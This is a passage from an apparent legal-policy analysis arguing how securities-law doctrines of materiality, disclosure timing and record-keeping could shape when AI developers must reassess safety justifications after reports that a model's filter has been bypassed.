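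The main argument against a bright line is that people can stay just below it, as Levitt's companies did. An AI developer could do the same if its policy required a reassessment only when a filter failed in more than 5 per cent of attempts. It might choose easy test questions, or stop testing while the failure rate was at 4.9 per cent. The SEC staff's answer was to treat suspicious closeness to the line as a sign that the result matters. A regulator can do this, but it first has to notice the pattern and find out whether it was deliberate.

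Bright lines also leave out everything they do not measure. A filter that fails once in a thousand attempts may be adequate if it lets through textbook chemistry, but dangerously weak if it lets through the hardest step in making a pathogen. Separate limits for different kinds of failure work for dangers that experts already understand well, but nobody can write a limit for a failure they have not imagined. The Supreme Court rejected Basic's rule on merger talks partly because it would have left out important facts.

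Much of this disagreement goes away if the threshold can only trigger action, never rule it out. The accountants used 5 per cent as a safe harbour that let them ignore anything smaller, and Matrixx wanted to use statistical significance in the same way. A policy could instead say that a result above the threshold always obliges the developer to act, while a result below it still requires judgement. The developer would gain much less by staying just under the line. The rule would still be predictable for results above it, and insiders could not argue their way out of acting on them.

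### Combining a list with a general standard

Publicly traded companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports to the SEC. The form combines fixed rules with judgement. Some entries, such as those on bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive, require a report whether or not the company considers the event important. Others, such as those on major contracts and cybersecurity incidents, include a materiality test. At least one sets a numerical threshold, so most companies need not report an unregistered sale of shares that amounts to less than 1 per cent of those outstanding.

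The form ends with an optional entry for anything else a company considers important to its shareholders, so the form does not require a company to report every material event. The general standard comes partly from other rules, such as Rule 10b-5, which applies whether or not a fact is on the form's list.

This design avoids arguments about whether to disclose events that nearly always matter. A company may change auditors for an innocent reason, but the change can also mean that the old auditor refused to approve its accounts, so investors should hear about it either way. The EU Code's Measure 7.6 also pairs examples with a general standard, but it prevents fewer arguments because most of its examples depend on the word "materially".

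The biology developer could write a more useful list. It might include a report, from anyone, that gives instructions for getting past the filter, and a measured failure rate higher than the one its safety justification assumed. Either would require staff to repeat the attempts, which takes little enough effort to be worth doing even if most reports turn out to be wrong. Staff would then use the general standard to decide whether the results justified a full reassessment. They would also apply it to anything not on the list, such as a discovery that the filter works only in English.

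Busy staff may treat the list as complete, much as accountants began to treat 5 per cent as the end of the analysis. New ways of attacking models will also appear faster than anyone revises the list. A developer could guard against both problems by recording why it dismissed each report the list didn't cover. If staff kept dismissing reports of the same kind, an auditor could see from those records that the list needed another entry.

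## When a duty to act arises, and how fast

Under American securities law, a fact can be material without anyone having a duty to act on it. An AI risk policy has a similar gap if it defines "material" but doesn't specify who must look for material information or how soon they must act on it.

### Silence and half-truths

Rule 10b-5 imposes no general duty to disclose material facts. In *Basic* (the opinion is on Open Casebook), the appeals court accepted that the company did not have to reveal its merger talks, but that anything it did publish could not be "so incomplete as to mislead". The Supreme Court agreed that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, and it treated "no comment" as silence. Basic's shareholders could sue because the company had denied the talks.

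Another rule can create a duty to speak. For example, the SEC's rule on management's discussion requires companies to disclose known trends. Appeals courts disagreed about whether investors could sue under Rule 10b-5 when a company said nothing about a trend it was required to disclose. The Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

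A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 per cent sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for heavy fuel oil was declining, and Macquarie's shares fell by about 41 per cent. Moab, an investor, argued that the company should have disclosed how much its business depended on the oil.

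The Court held unanimously that a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing on a subject, does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A half-truth does, because it leaves out something needed to understand what the company did say. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake, which is a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents and a half-truth if he tells them he had dessert. Moab had argued that investors know about the disclosure requirement and so take silence to mean there is no trend to disclose. The Court replied that the rule refers to "statements made", and that Moab's argument would turn every missing disclosure into a half-truth.

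The decision left in place Macquarie's duty to describe known trends, which the SEC can still enforce. A separate statute also lets investors sue over pure omissions of required facts from a registration statement, the document a company files to offer shares to the public. A newly listed AI developer therefore faces a stricter rule for omissions from its offering document than for later omissions.

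If the biology developer had never mentioned its filter to investors, keeping quiet about the researcher's report would be a pure omission. If the developer wrote in August that it "has a filter to block dangerous requests", an investor could call this a half-truth. The Court declined to explain when a statement is incomplete enough to mislead, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to say less about safety.

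### Correcting and updating

A company may also learn that something it said earlier is wrong. If the statement was false when the company made it, even though the company believed it, American courts generally recognise a duty to correct it. They disagree about whether the company must update a statement that was true at first and went out of date.

Suppose the biology developer told investors in March, "Our filter blocks every request for help with a pathogen." The researcher's report in July suggests that this was false all along, so the company may have to correct it. If the company had written, "Nobody outside the company has got past our filter," the statement would have been true in March and false by July. Either statement would leave investors equally misinformed in July, but some courts would require the company to correct only the first.

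The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a duty to update in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a case about warranty costs for diesel engines. It reasoned that under securities law, courts must judge a statement by the facts when it was made, so a reasonable forecast does not become fraudulent because events turn out differently. In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), Abbott had filed its annual report on 9 March 1999, and eight days later the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter demanding that it fix quality problems. The same court held that Abbott did not have to correct the report, since nothing in it had been wrong on 9 March. Judge Easterbrook added that American law relies on periodic reports and does not require companies to disclose news continuously.

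The Third Circuit accepted a duty to update in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had told shareholders that its guideline was to keep debt in the upper 60s as a percentage of total capital. It then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple for $1.7 billion, a purchase that raised its debt to about 80 per cent of total capital. The court let the shareholders' claim continue because a jury could find that Quaker should have updated the guideline once the purchase made it unrealistic.

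A reassessment trigger resembles the duty to update more than the duty to correct. A safety justification may have been sound on the evidence available when the developer wrote it, and the trigger is meant to make the developer check whether it still is. The usual objection to a duty to update, that a company would have to monitor everything it had ever said, is weaker for safety justifications, because a developer has relatively few of them and relies on each one for as long as the model is in use. For shareholder votes, the SEC has written something like a duty to update into Rule 14a-9, which covers earlier statements that have "become" false or misleading.

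### A timetable for cyberattacks

Regulators can avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance that certain events create a duty to disclose. Since 18 December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. In an SEC (2023) speech, Erik Gerding, then director of the division that reviews company filings, explained that the agency had kept the Supreme Court's definition of materiality and added a timetable:

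1. **Discovery.** The company learns of an incident. A series of related intrusions can count as a single incident, so the company cannot simply dismiss ten small attacks through the same flaw one by one.
2. **Determination.** The company decides whether the incident is material. It must do so "without unreasonable delay after discovery", but the SEC set no number of days, because companies often need to investigate first.
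3. **Filing.** If the incident is material, the company must report it within four business days of the determination. The report covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, and can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.
4. **Amendment.** If the company does not yet have some of the required facts, it must say so in the report. It then has four business days to add them once it has determined them or they become available.

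Under these rules, a company that discovers a break-in on Monday 1 June 2026 and decides on Friday 12 June that it is material must report it by Thursday 18 June.

The company can postpone the report if the US Attorney General concludes that publishing it would substantially endanger national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing before the report is due. According to SEC staff guidance, asking for a delay does not extend the deadline, so a company that has heard nothing by 18 June must file. If the Attorney General grants a delay and later gives notice that the danger has passed, the company must file within four business days of that notice.

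The staff also considered what happens if the company pays a ransom and the attacker returns the stolen data. The company must still decide whether the incident was material, and cannot assume it was immaterial just because it is over. A similar rule would help with AI models. If the biology developer blocked the researcher's phrasing the next morning, that would fix one weakness, but her success might also show that the original tests were too easy.

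A company has some protection from Rule 10b-5 liability for failing to file a report under Item 1.05 on time, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024).

### What companies did

Companies reported quickly at first. The law firm Debevoise (2024) found that the first 11 companies to use Item 1.05 tended to disclose incidents before working out their financial effects. The 26 companies that had used it by the time of Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) took a median of 4.5 business days, and an average of 7.88, to report an incident after detecting it. Nearly half reported within four business days of detection, although the four-day limit starts only when the company determines that the incident is material.

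This speed did not always mean that companies had made the determination quickly. Only seven of the 26 identified a material impact in their first report, and two more did so later. AT&T reported that hackers had stolen phone and text-message records of nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. SEC staff asked why the company had used Item 1.05. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

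In May 2024 Gerding encouraged companies to use an entry other than Item 1.05, such as the optional Item 8.01, for incidents that they considered immaterial or had not yet assessed. Seventeen companies had used Item 1.05 before the statement, and nine more used it by the end of the year. The number using Item 8.01 rose from six before the statement to 28 after it. If a company later decides that an incident it reported voluntarily was material, it must also report the incident under Item 1.05 within four business days of that decision.

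The figures on timing leave out every incident that a company judged immaterial and never mentioned. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company met the deadline, because few filings give the date when the company judged the incident material. The data vendor edgar.tools found that date in only 12 filings, nine of which met the four-day limit. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that later amendments are often just as vague about when the company discovered the additional information.

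Item 1.05 was still in force in the summer of 2026, but its future was uncertain. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins complained that the agency's main disclosure rules produce "a plethora of undisputably immaterial information" and ordered a comprehensive review of them. Banking groups responded in April with ICBA's *Final Joint Financial Trades Reg S-K Cyber Comment Letter* (2026), which urges the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and a related rule on annual disclosures.

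American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reports the banks' argument that the public reports required by the rule show attackers which companies are vulnerable, and that extortionists use the rule as leverage. One ransomware gang told the SEC about its own attack, hoping that the victim would pay. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, answers that the reports contain no technical details that would help an attacker, and that without the reports the public could not see how often serious incidents happen.

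The banks object to publication but accept that companies should notify bank regulators in confidence. Even if they succeed, their argument will not count against requiring an AI developer to decide quickly whether a newly discovered flaw is material, because the developer could do that without publishing instructions for exploiting the flaw.

### Continuous disclosure in the European Union

European law starts from the opposite assumption to Judge Easterbrook's. Under Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company must publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it, even if it has never said anything on the subject. The company may delay publication to protect its legitimate interests, such as a negotiation that publicity would ruin, but only if it keeps the information confidential and meets a condition meant to keep the public from being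 misled.

This duty is awkward to apply to decisions that take months. After the *Geltl* judgment about Daimler, each step towards a decision could qualify as inside information. Since 5 June 2026, an amendment has required companies to publish only the final event, rather than each step, as soon as possible after it occurs. Until then, a company must keep the earlier steps confidential, and insiders still may not trade on them.

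The amendment also changed the condition for delaying other disclosures. Previously, a company could delay only if doing so was unlikely to mislead the public. Now it can delay only if the information it withholds does not contrast with its latest public statement on the same matter. A company that has said nothing can therefore delay more easily than one that has given an assurance, much as in American law.

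Since June, a European company can therefore hold information that is important enough to restrict what its staff do but that it does not yet have to publish. An AI developer could treat early safety findings the same way. It might reasonably publish nothing about the researcher's report until it had repeated her attempts, but its staff would have to start work as soon as the report arrived.

### Putting off the decision

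The deadline in Item 1.05 has an obvious weakness, because the company controls when the four days begin. If it never determines that the incident is material, no report is due. The only check is the ban on unreasonable delay, and to enforce it a regulator must find out what happened inside the company.

When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it gave examples of unreasonable delay. In one, the board committee responsible for deciding materiality deliberately puts off its meeting past the time it normally takes to gather the members. In another, a company changes its internal procedures after an incident to give itself more time. These examples cover deliberate stalling, but a busy committee that keeps asking for one more test would be harder to fault.

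Anthropic's 30-day deadline for certain analyses has the same weakness, since it starts when the company makes a determination. The EU Code is better because its "reasonable amount of time" starts when the provider becomes aware of the grounds for an update, although a provider can still argue about when it became aware.

A fixed deadline for the determination itself would leave less room for delay, but it could force a decision before there is enough evidence. Staff who had to decide on the fifth day might call a finding immaterial because they had not yet proved it was serious. A developer could avoid this by treating a missed deadline as a decision to reassess. The SEC's 1989 test for management's discussion worked similarly, since managers who could not rule out an event had to assume it would happen.

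### Not looking

A company can also avoid a deadline by never learning the facts that would start it. The SEC's staff addressed this for another Form 8-K item, which covers certain off-balance-sheet debts. When asked how a company could disclose an obligation it did not know about, the staff replied that companies must maintain procedures designed to collect and report the required information in time.

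That entry also caps the extra time a company can gain from ignorance at four business days. If the company was not a party to the transaction that created the obligation, its four business days begin when an executive officer learns of the obligation, or on the fourth business day after the obligation arises, whichever comes first. This works for debts because a contract has a date. Nobody can say on which day a model's safeguards became inadequate, so an AI policy has to rely more on requiring developers to look for such failures.

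The SEC has penalised companies for weak procedures. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* describes a settlement with the printing company R.R. Donnelley over security monitoring that had too few resources and alerts that staff did not pass on properly. But in July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, including a claim that poor cybersecurity violated the rules on internal accounting controls. The judge held that those rules are about the accuracy of financial information. Securities law can require a company to pass what it knows to the people who decide on disclosure, but it provides much weaker grounds for requiring the company to search for security flaws.

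An AI policy needs a stronger duty to look for new information. Without one, a developer that stopped paying outsiders to report flaws would reassess its models less often and might appear safer than a more careful competitor. The Code's requirement to keep monitoring models after release helps prevent this.

### Judging a decision afterwards

Suppose the biology developer dismisses the researcher's report in July, and in December someone uses the same phrasing to get serious help with a pathogen. The report will then seem like an obvious warning, even though in July it may have been one of 200 reports, most of them worthless.

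American courts try to judge a company by what it knew when it acted. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), a suit over bad loans at Chase Manhattan Bank, Judge Friendly objected to what he called "fraud by hindsight". The plaintiffs had pointed to problems disclosed in the bank's later annual reports and argued that it should have disclosed them earlier. Under Rule 10b-5, investors must also show that the company intended to deceive them or, in most courts, was at least reckless, so a bad outcome is not enough. Judging by what was known at the time also means that a developer that ignored strong evidence that its model could be misused made a poor decision, even if nobody ever misused it.

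Courts and regulators rely heavily on documents from the time. Flagstar, a bank, suffered a cyberattack in January 2021. According to Debevoise, the bank reported on 25 January that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information", but the SEC alleged that the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken customer data. Flagstar disclosed the theft on 9 February. In December 2024 it paid $3.5 million to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC could date the bank's knowledge to 24 January, so the case did not depend on what the bank should have guessed.

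The SEC also found that Flagstar's procedures lacked guidance on which factors to consider in assessing materiality, who should assess it and how to document the assessment. The people responsible for disclosure had received regular updates on the attack, so collecting information was not enough.

### What a trigger needs

Besides a definition of "material", a reassessment trigger needs a duty to look for relevant information, a deadline for deciding whether it is material, and a record of each decision not to reassess. The biology developer could write all three into its policy. It might, for example, test its filter against newly published attacks every month and repeat any outsider's successful attack within five business days. A named person would then have ten business days to decide whether the result was material, and a missed deadline would start a full reassessment. The right periods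 would depend on the danger and how long the tests take. A policy could also require the developer to restrict the model at once if a finding looked serious enough.

The record matters most when the developer decides to do nothing, because a reassessment leaves its own evidence. A 2016 European Commission regulation offers a model. It required companies that delayed disclosing inside information to record when the information first existed, when they decided to delay, and who decided. For the researcher's report, the developer could note the date it arrived, the result of repeating her fifty attempts, the failure rate that the safety justification had assumed, and the reason for leaving the justification unchanged. It should also note what further evidence would change its mind. If a second researcher then got past the filter in September, staff could compare the new result with that note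 and would have more trouble dismissing it as another isolated report.

Keeping such records creates legal risk for the developer, because a note explaining why it dismissed a warning could become the main exhibit in a lawsuit. Its lawyers may prefer staff to write as little as possible. If a policy merely recommends records, they will probably contain little detail. The policy should therefore treat a report with no recorded decision as one that the developer has not yet assessed, with the deadline still running.

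## Whether securities law is the right source of meaning

The case for reading AI risk policies in the light of securities law has four premises:

1. AI policies and laws use "material" without defining it.
2. Courts give an undefined legal term its established meaning.
3. Securities law has the best-developed meaning of "material".
4. Securities law uses the word for a purpose close enough to that of a reassessment trigger.

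None of the AI policies, laws and commentaries discussed so far makes this argument. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws its legal models for AI developers from nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. Anthropic comes closest when it defines "significantly redacted" by what a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important. That definition has the same form as the reasonable-investor test, but it applies only to redactions.

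### An undefined word

The AI texts leave "material" undefined, apart from Google's, which defines it circularly. The Code even uses the word to define a "similar model", which is one with "materially similar" capabilities, propensities and affordances. It is less clear how a court should decide what the word means.

Justice Thomas (2016) stated the standard American rule in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States*, usually called *Escobar*. When Congress uses a term from the common law (the rules judges have developed through their decisions), it intends the term to keep its "well-settled meaning" unless something indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court was interpreting the word "fraudulent" in the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the federal government. Judges had long treated some half-truths as fraud, so the Act covered them too.

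This principle would help most with California's ban on a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, because that ban resembles the law of fraud. California's legislature is not Congress, but a state court might well reason the same way. It would probably start with the general law of misrepresentation, though, rather than securities law. As Thomas summarised the general law, a matter is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. It is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that the particular recipient attaches importance to it, even though a reasonable person would not. The reasonable-investor test has no equivalent of this second rule. If a developer knew that state officials were especially worried about one kind of filter failure and told them something false about it, the statement could therefore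 be material even if a reasonable person would not think it important.

The principle gives much less support to borrowing a meaning for reassessment triggers. A company's policy is not a statute, and the safety staff who helped write it may have meant the word only in its ordinary sense. Their lawyers probably knew the securities meaning, which is some reason to consider it. But judges have no settled doctrine on when new evidence "materially undermines" an argument for a model's safety.

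American decisions also do not bind anyone interpreting EU law, and the Code says it should be read in light of its purpose. The recitals of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code containing Measure 7.6, add that readers should follow any guidance from the AI Office. They also endorse two principles that can lead to different answers. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific data is a reason for care, which favours reopening the biology developer's assessment while nobody knows whether the researcher's partial answers would help an attacker. Under the principle of proportionality, scrutiny should match the risk and developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, which favours limiting the new work to the filter.

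A European court looking to securities law for comparison could also use Europe's own "realistic prospect" test from *Geltl*, which suits reassessment triggers less well than the American formula.

### Three meanings in one merger agreement

An American court would still have to choose among several established meanings of "material". Vice Chancellor Laster (2018), in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, had to deal with three in one dispute. Fresenius Kabi, a German pharmaceutical company, agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share, but tried to withdraw a year later.

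Fresenius could refuse to complete the purchase if Akorn had suffered a "material adverse effect". Merger agreements commonly include such a clause to protect the buyer if something goes badly wrong with the target company before the sale is complete. Laster noted that the agreement defined the phrase as something that "has a material adverse effect", as these agreements usually do. Google's definition is therefore not unusual in being circular, but merger lawyers can rely on years of court decisions about what their phrase means.

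Those judges have made the clause very hard to use. In *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2001), Tyson Foods had agreed to buy IBP, the largest beef distributor in the United States. A severe winter then hurt both companies, and Tyson regretted the price. IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen by 64 per cent, but the court found no material adverse effect and ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. The court read the clause as a "backstop" against unknown events, according to a summary by the law firm Katten. The events must also threaten the target's earnings for a long time, which Laster took to mean years rather than months. One bad winter in a cyclical business did not meet that standard. The judge was "confessedly torn", and thought the answer would have been different if IBP had been on course to earn $200 million a year, about half its recent average.

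Akorn's decline was worse and looked more lasting. In 2017 its revenue fell by 25 per cent and its operating profit turned into a loss, mainly because new competitors had entered the market for its best-selling products. Laster saw no reason to expect them to leave, and he let Fresenius withdraw. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2018) believed no Delaware court had let a buyer terminate a merger on this ground before. The Supreme Court of Delaware (2018) upheld the decision two months later.

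The second meaning was "material breach". Fresenius would have lost its right to terminate if it had itself materially breached the agreement. For about a week in February 2018, it had pursued a strategy for antitrust approval that broke its promises. Laster called this a technical breach but not a material one. Under the common law, a breach is material only if it goes to "the root or essence of the agreement".

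The third came from Akorn's promise to meet its obligations "in all material respects". Akorn argued that this meant avoiding a material breach. Laster disagreed because people who draft merger agreements use the phrase to exclude "small, de minimis, and nitpicky issues", which is a much lower bar. He accepted Fresenius's proposal to judge the breach by the reasonable-investor test from *TSC*.

This is the best precedent for borrowing the securities-law test. Laster remarked on "the oddity of relying on a disclosure-based standard to evaluate contractual compliance", but he used it anyway because it suited the clause's purpose. But the clause protected a company that was making an investment, so it made sense to judge materiality from a reasonable investor's perspective. A trigger that protects the public from a dangerous model has no such connection with investors. Laster also gave "material"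 other meanings elsewhere in the same opinion, so he cannot have thought that the word always implies the securities test.

### Government contracts, advertising and nuclear safety

The False Claims Act punishes companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money, and makes them pay three times what the government lost. *Escobar* began with the death of a teenager who had received counselling at a Massachusetts clinic under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Her parents alleged that only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed, and that the clinic had billed Medicaid as if its staff were qualified.

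Thomas called the Act's materiality standard "demanding", even though its wording sounds almost as easy to satisfy as the "might" standard that the Supreme Court rejected in *TSC*. The Act defines "material" as having "a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing" a payment. But a violation is not material merely because the government could have refused to pay. At the hearing, the government had argued that if it required contractors to use American-made staplers, a supplier that concealed its foreign staplers would violate the Act even if officials routinely paid such claims. The Court rejected this argument and said that if the government pays in full despite knowing about a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation is immaterial.

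It would be dangerous to use this kind of evidence for a reassessment trigger. In *Escobar*, the relevant practice was the government's, and the government stood to lose the money, whereas an AI developer would be citing its own practice. A developer that had ignored twenty reports of ways around its filter could present that record as proof that the twenty-first was immaterial.

Consumer law sets a lower bar for materiality than securities law. The FTC (1983), the federal agency that polices deceptive advertising, considers information material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it. Two commissioners dissented from the policy statement that set out this test, but the FTC (2016) later repeated it. The agency presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to advertise something it thinks consumers don't care about. It also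 treats claims and omissions as material if they "significantly involve health, safety" or other matters that would concern a reasonable consumer. When no presumption applies, it may look for evidence such as a survey, testimony, or the higher price that people pay for the advertised feature.

An AI policy could usefully adopt a similar presumption. It could treat any successful attack on a safeguard as material unless the developer recorded a good reason to think otherwise. Of the two engineers, the one who wanted to dismiss the report would then have to justify doing so. But nearly everything in a safety policy concerns safety, so the presumption would have to cover narrower categories than the FTC's.

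The word "material" also has a history in nuclear law. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), a federal appeals court upheld penalties of $32,500 against a power company for seven "material false statements" in connection with a reactor licence. The company had not told the regulator about geological faults at the site. The court held that omissions counted, and that the company could be liable even if it had not known its statements were false. A safety regulator is much closer to the AI Office than an investor is, but the case concerned what a company must tell the regulator, not when it must reconsider its own conclusions.

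### One report under five standards

Suppose the biology developer has shareholders and has agreed to a takeover. It also supplies its model to a federal agency under a contract that requires a working filter, and it advertises that the filter "blocks every request for help with a pathogen". The researcher then reports her three successes in fifty attempts. The table lists the standards from the most demanding to the least.

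| Standard | Question | Likely answer for the researcher's report |
|---|---|---|
| Material adverse effect | Does it threaten the company's earnings for years? | No, unless it drives away customers for a long time |
| Material breach of contract | Does it defeat the purpose of the contract? | Probably not, unless the agency chose the model for its filter |
| False Claims Act | Would the agency probably have refused to pay? | Depends largely on how the agency has treated similar failures |
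| Reasonable investor | Is there a substantial likelihood that she would consider it important? | Uncertain, and more likely if the company depends on this model |
| Consumer deception | Is it likely to affect a consumer's choice? | Yes, because it contradicts an express claim about safety |

The ranking is approximate because the standards concern different people and different decisions, and the order of the second and third could change with the facts. "In all material respects" ranks alongside the reasonable-investor standard, since Laster used the same test for it.

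The threshold for materiality seems to depend partly on the consequences of meeting it. Judges are reluctant to let a buyer abandon a merger that both sides spent months planning, so they require an effect that lasts for years. The FTC's threshold is lower. It protects large numbers of people who cannot easily check a claim about safety, and a company can avoid liability by not making the claim. If that pattern holds, a duty only to reassess a risk should have a fairly low threshold.

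Securities law has the most to offer on the problems a developer faces. Judges in securities cases have worked out how to treat uncertain events, small numbers of reports, and facts the reader already knows. The law on material adverse effects is also detailed, but mostly about company earnings. A developer can therefore learn methods from securities law without assuming that its threshold for materiality is the right one.

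### The costs of each mistake

Any threshold will sometimes include information that turns out to be trivial and exclude information that turns out to be important. In a disclosure document, a trivial fact only adds clutter, but under an AI risk policy it can trigger a needless reassessment, which uses up resources and may delay the release of a model that would have helped medical researchers. If the threshold excludes an important fact, a needed reassessment may not happen and people may die, which no later payment can put right.

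Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, deals more directly than securities law with whether a precaution is worth its cost. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 decision that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. The court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A reassessment is also a precaution, so a developer can ask whether it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

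Responding to a report is worthwhile if *q* × *h* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the chance that the report reveals a real flaw in the safety justification, *h* is the chance that such a flaw would lead to a disaster if nobody dealt with it, *D* is the damage from the disaster, and *C* is the cost of responding.

Suppose *h* is 2 per cent, a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, a full reassessment costs $2 million, and repeating the researcher's fifty attempts costs $5,000. Each uncorrected flaw would then cost $20 million on average. The table shows how large *q* must be for each response to be worth its cost.

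| Damage from a disaster | Full reassessment | Repeating the fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |
| $10 billion | 1% | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) |

These inputs are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate *h*. The table also assumes that the response would find the flaw and lead to its repair. If that happened only half the time, every threshold would double. Repeating the attempts may also lead to further expensive work, which the $5,000 does not include. Even so, the thresholds for a full reassessment are well below 50 per cent, and those for a quick check are so low that almost any coherent report would meet them.

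### Whether "might" would be better

These figures seem to support the "might" standard that the Supreme Court rejected. The Court's concerns about large damages and excessive disclosure matter less here, because a developer doesn't owe damages for reopening a risk assessment and doesn't have to publish every report it investigates.

But a developer can act on unlikely dangers without adopting the "might" standard. A safety specialist who learned of a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw in a justification would surely consider this important, because the possible harm is so large.

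The choice between "would" and "might" matters when competent people disagree about the importance of a finding, as the two engineers do. Under "would", the developer could side with the engineer who dismissed the report and argue that his view was reasonable, whereas under "might" the other engineer's concern would be enough, provided that it was reasonable too. When a mistake could kill people, there is a good case for settling such disagreements in favour of investigating.

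The usual reply is that people pay less attention when alarms are constant. If the developer received 200 reports a year and a reasonable person might think each one important, full reassessments would cost $400 million. Staff who had found nothing in the first 150 reassessments would probably take less care over the next one. Thomas made a similar point about government contractors, who are often subject to thousands of rules. Making contractors liable under the Act for breaking any rule, he wrote, would "hardly help" them decide which rules to put first.

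A very low bar could also discourage a developer from looking for problems, because every discovery would lead to expensive work. Akorn shows how a company may behave when discoveries could harm it. After Akorn signed the merger agreement, it cancelled regular audits at four sites and replaced them with checks that would not look for new deficiencies. Its staff said the merger was the reason.

If the bar for materiality is too high, a developer could stop paying attention to information that falls below it. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's governance of nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even as formal rules were followed. A developer with a demanding definition of "material" could likewise overlook uncomfortable findings while its records showed that it had followed its policy each time.

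The worry about constant alarms applies mainly to responses that take a lot of work, so the threshold can depend on the response. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers run lighter tests and monitor their models continuously, then widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one, depending on what they find. A "might" standard would suit the decision to run a quick test, while a full reassessment could require the "reasonable grounds" in Measure 7.6.

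Fresenius did much the same. In October and November 2017 it received anonymous letters alleging that Akorn had broken regulatory requirements. The merger agreement gave it reasonable access to Akorn's staff and records, so it could investigate without first proving that the allegations were true or amounted to a material adverse effect. Its investigators found serious, widespread problems with the reliability of Akorn's data. Fresenius had to meet the higher standard only when it wanted to use those findings to end the merger.

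## Whose judgment the test should model

Courts can apply the reasonable-investor test partly because they know who the reader is and what she has to decide. An investor reads a company's disclosures to decide whether to buy or sell and how to vote, and a fact is important if it bears on that choice. The same person reads the information, makes the decision and loses money if she chooses badly.

In AI safety, these roles usually belong to different people. In the biology developer's case, a safety specialist can work out what the outside researcher's three successes mean, an executive decides whether the model stays on sale, and a stranger might catch the disease. A reassessment trigger therefore has to specify a different reader and a different decision, and no single person fits as well as the investor did.

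### Financial and impact materiality

A listed developer could keep the investor as the person whose judgment the test models. Under financial materiality, information is material if it is important to investors' decisions about a company's securities. Defenders argue that this standard also protects the public, because a company that harms people eventually loses money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Under impact materiality, importance depends on the company's effects on people and society, whether or not they cost the company money.

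In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested the defenders' prediction. They collected 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 in which AI systems contributed to harm, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used such systems. They used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings to investors into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after.

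Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching worked. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning before or after.

| | Company had disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company had not |
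|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it afterwards | 845 incidents | 99 incidents |
| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 incidents | 950 incidents |

The half that companies never disclosed was concentrated in certain types of risk. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, in which an AI system made an error, broke down or came under attack. They did so for only 2 per cent of social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 29 per cent of social system harms on average, compared with 1 per cent in the real data.

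Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that social system harms rarely cost the company anything. A failing product loses customers, and a person who suffers discrimination can sue, but harm to the public seldom gives any particular person a claim. The researchers did not measure costs, so they cannot rule out that companies omitted some harms that affected their finances. They also matched generously, counting even a vague warning about the right type of risk as disclosure.

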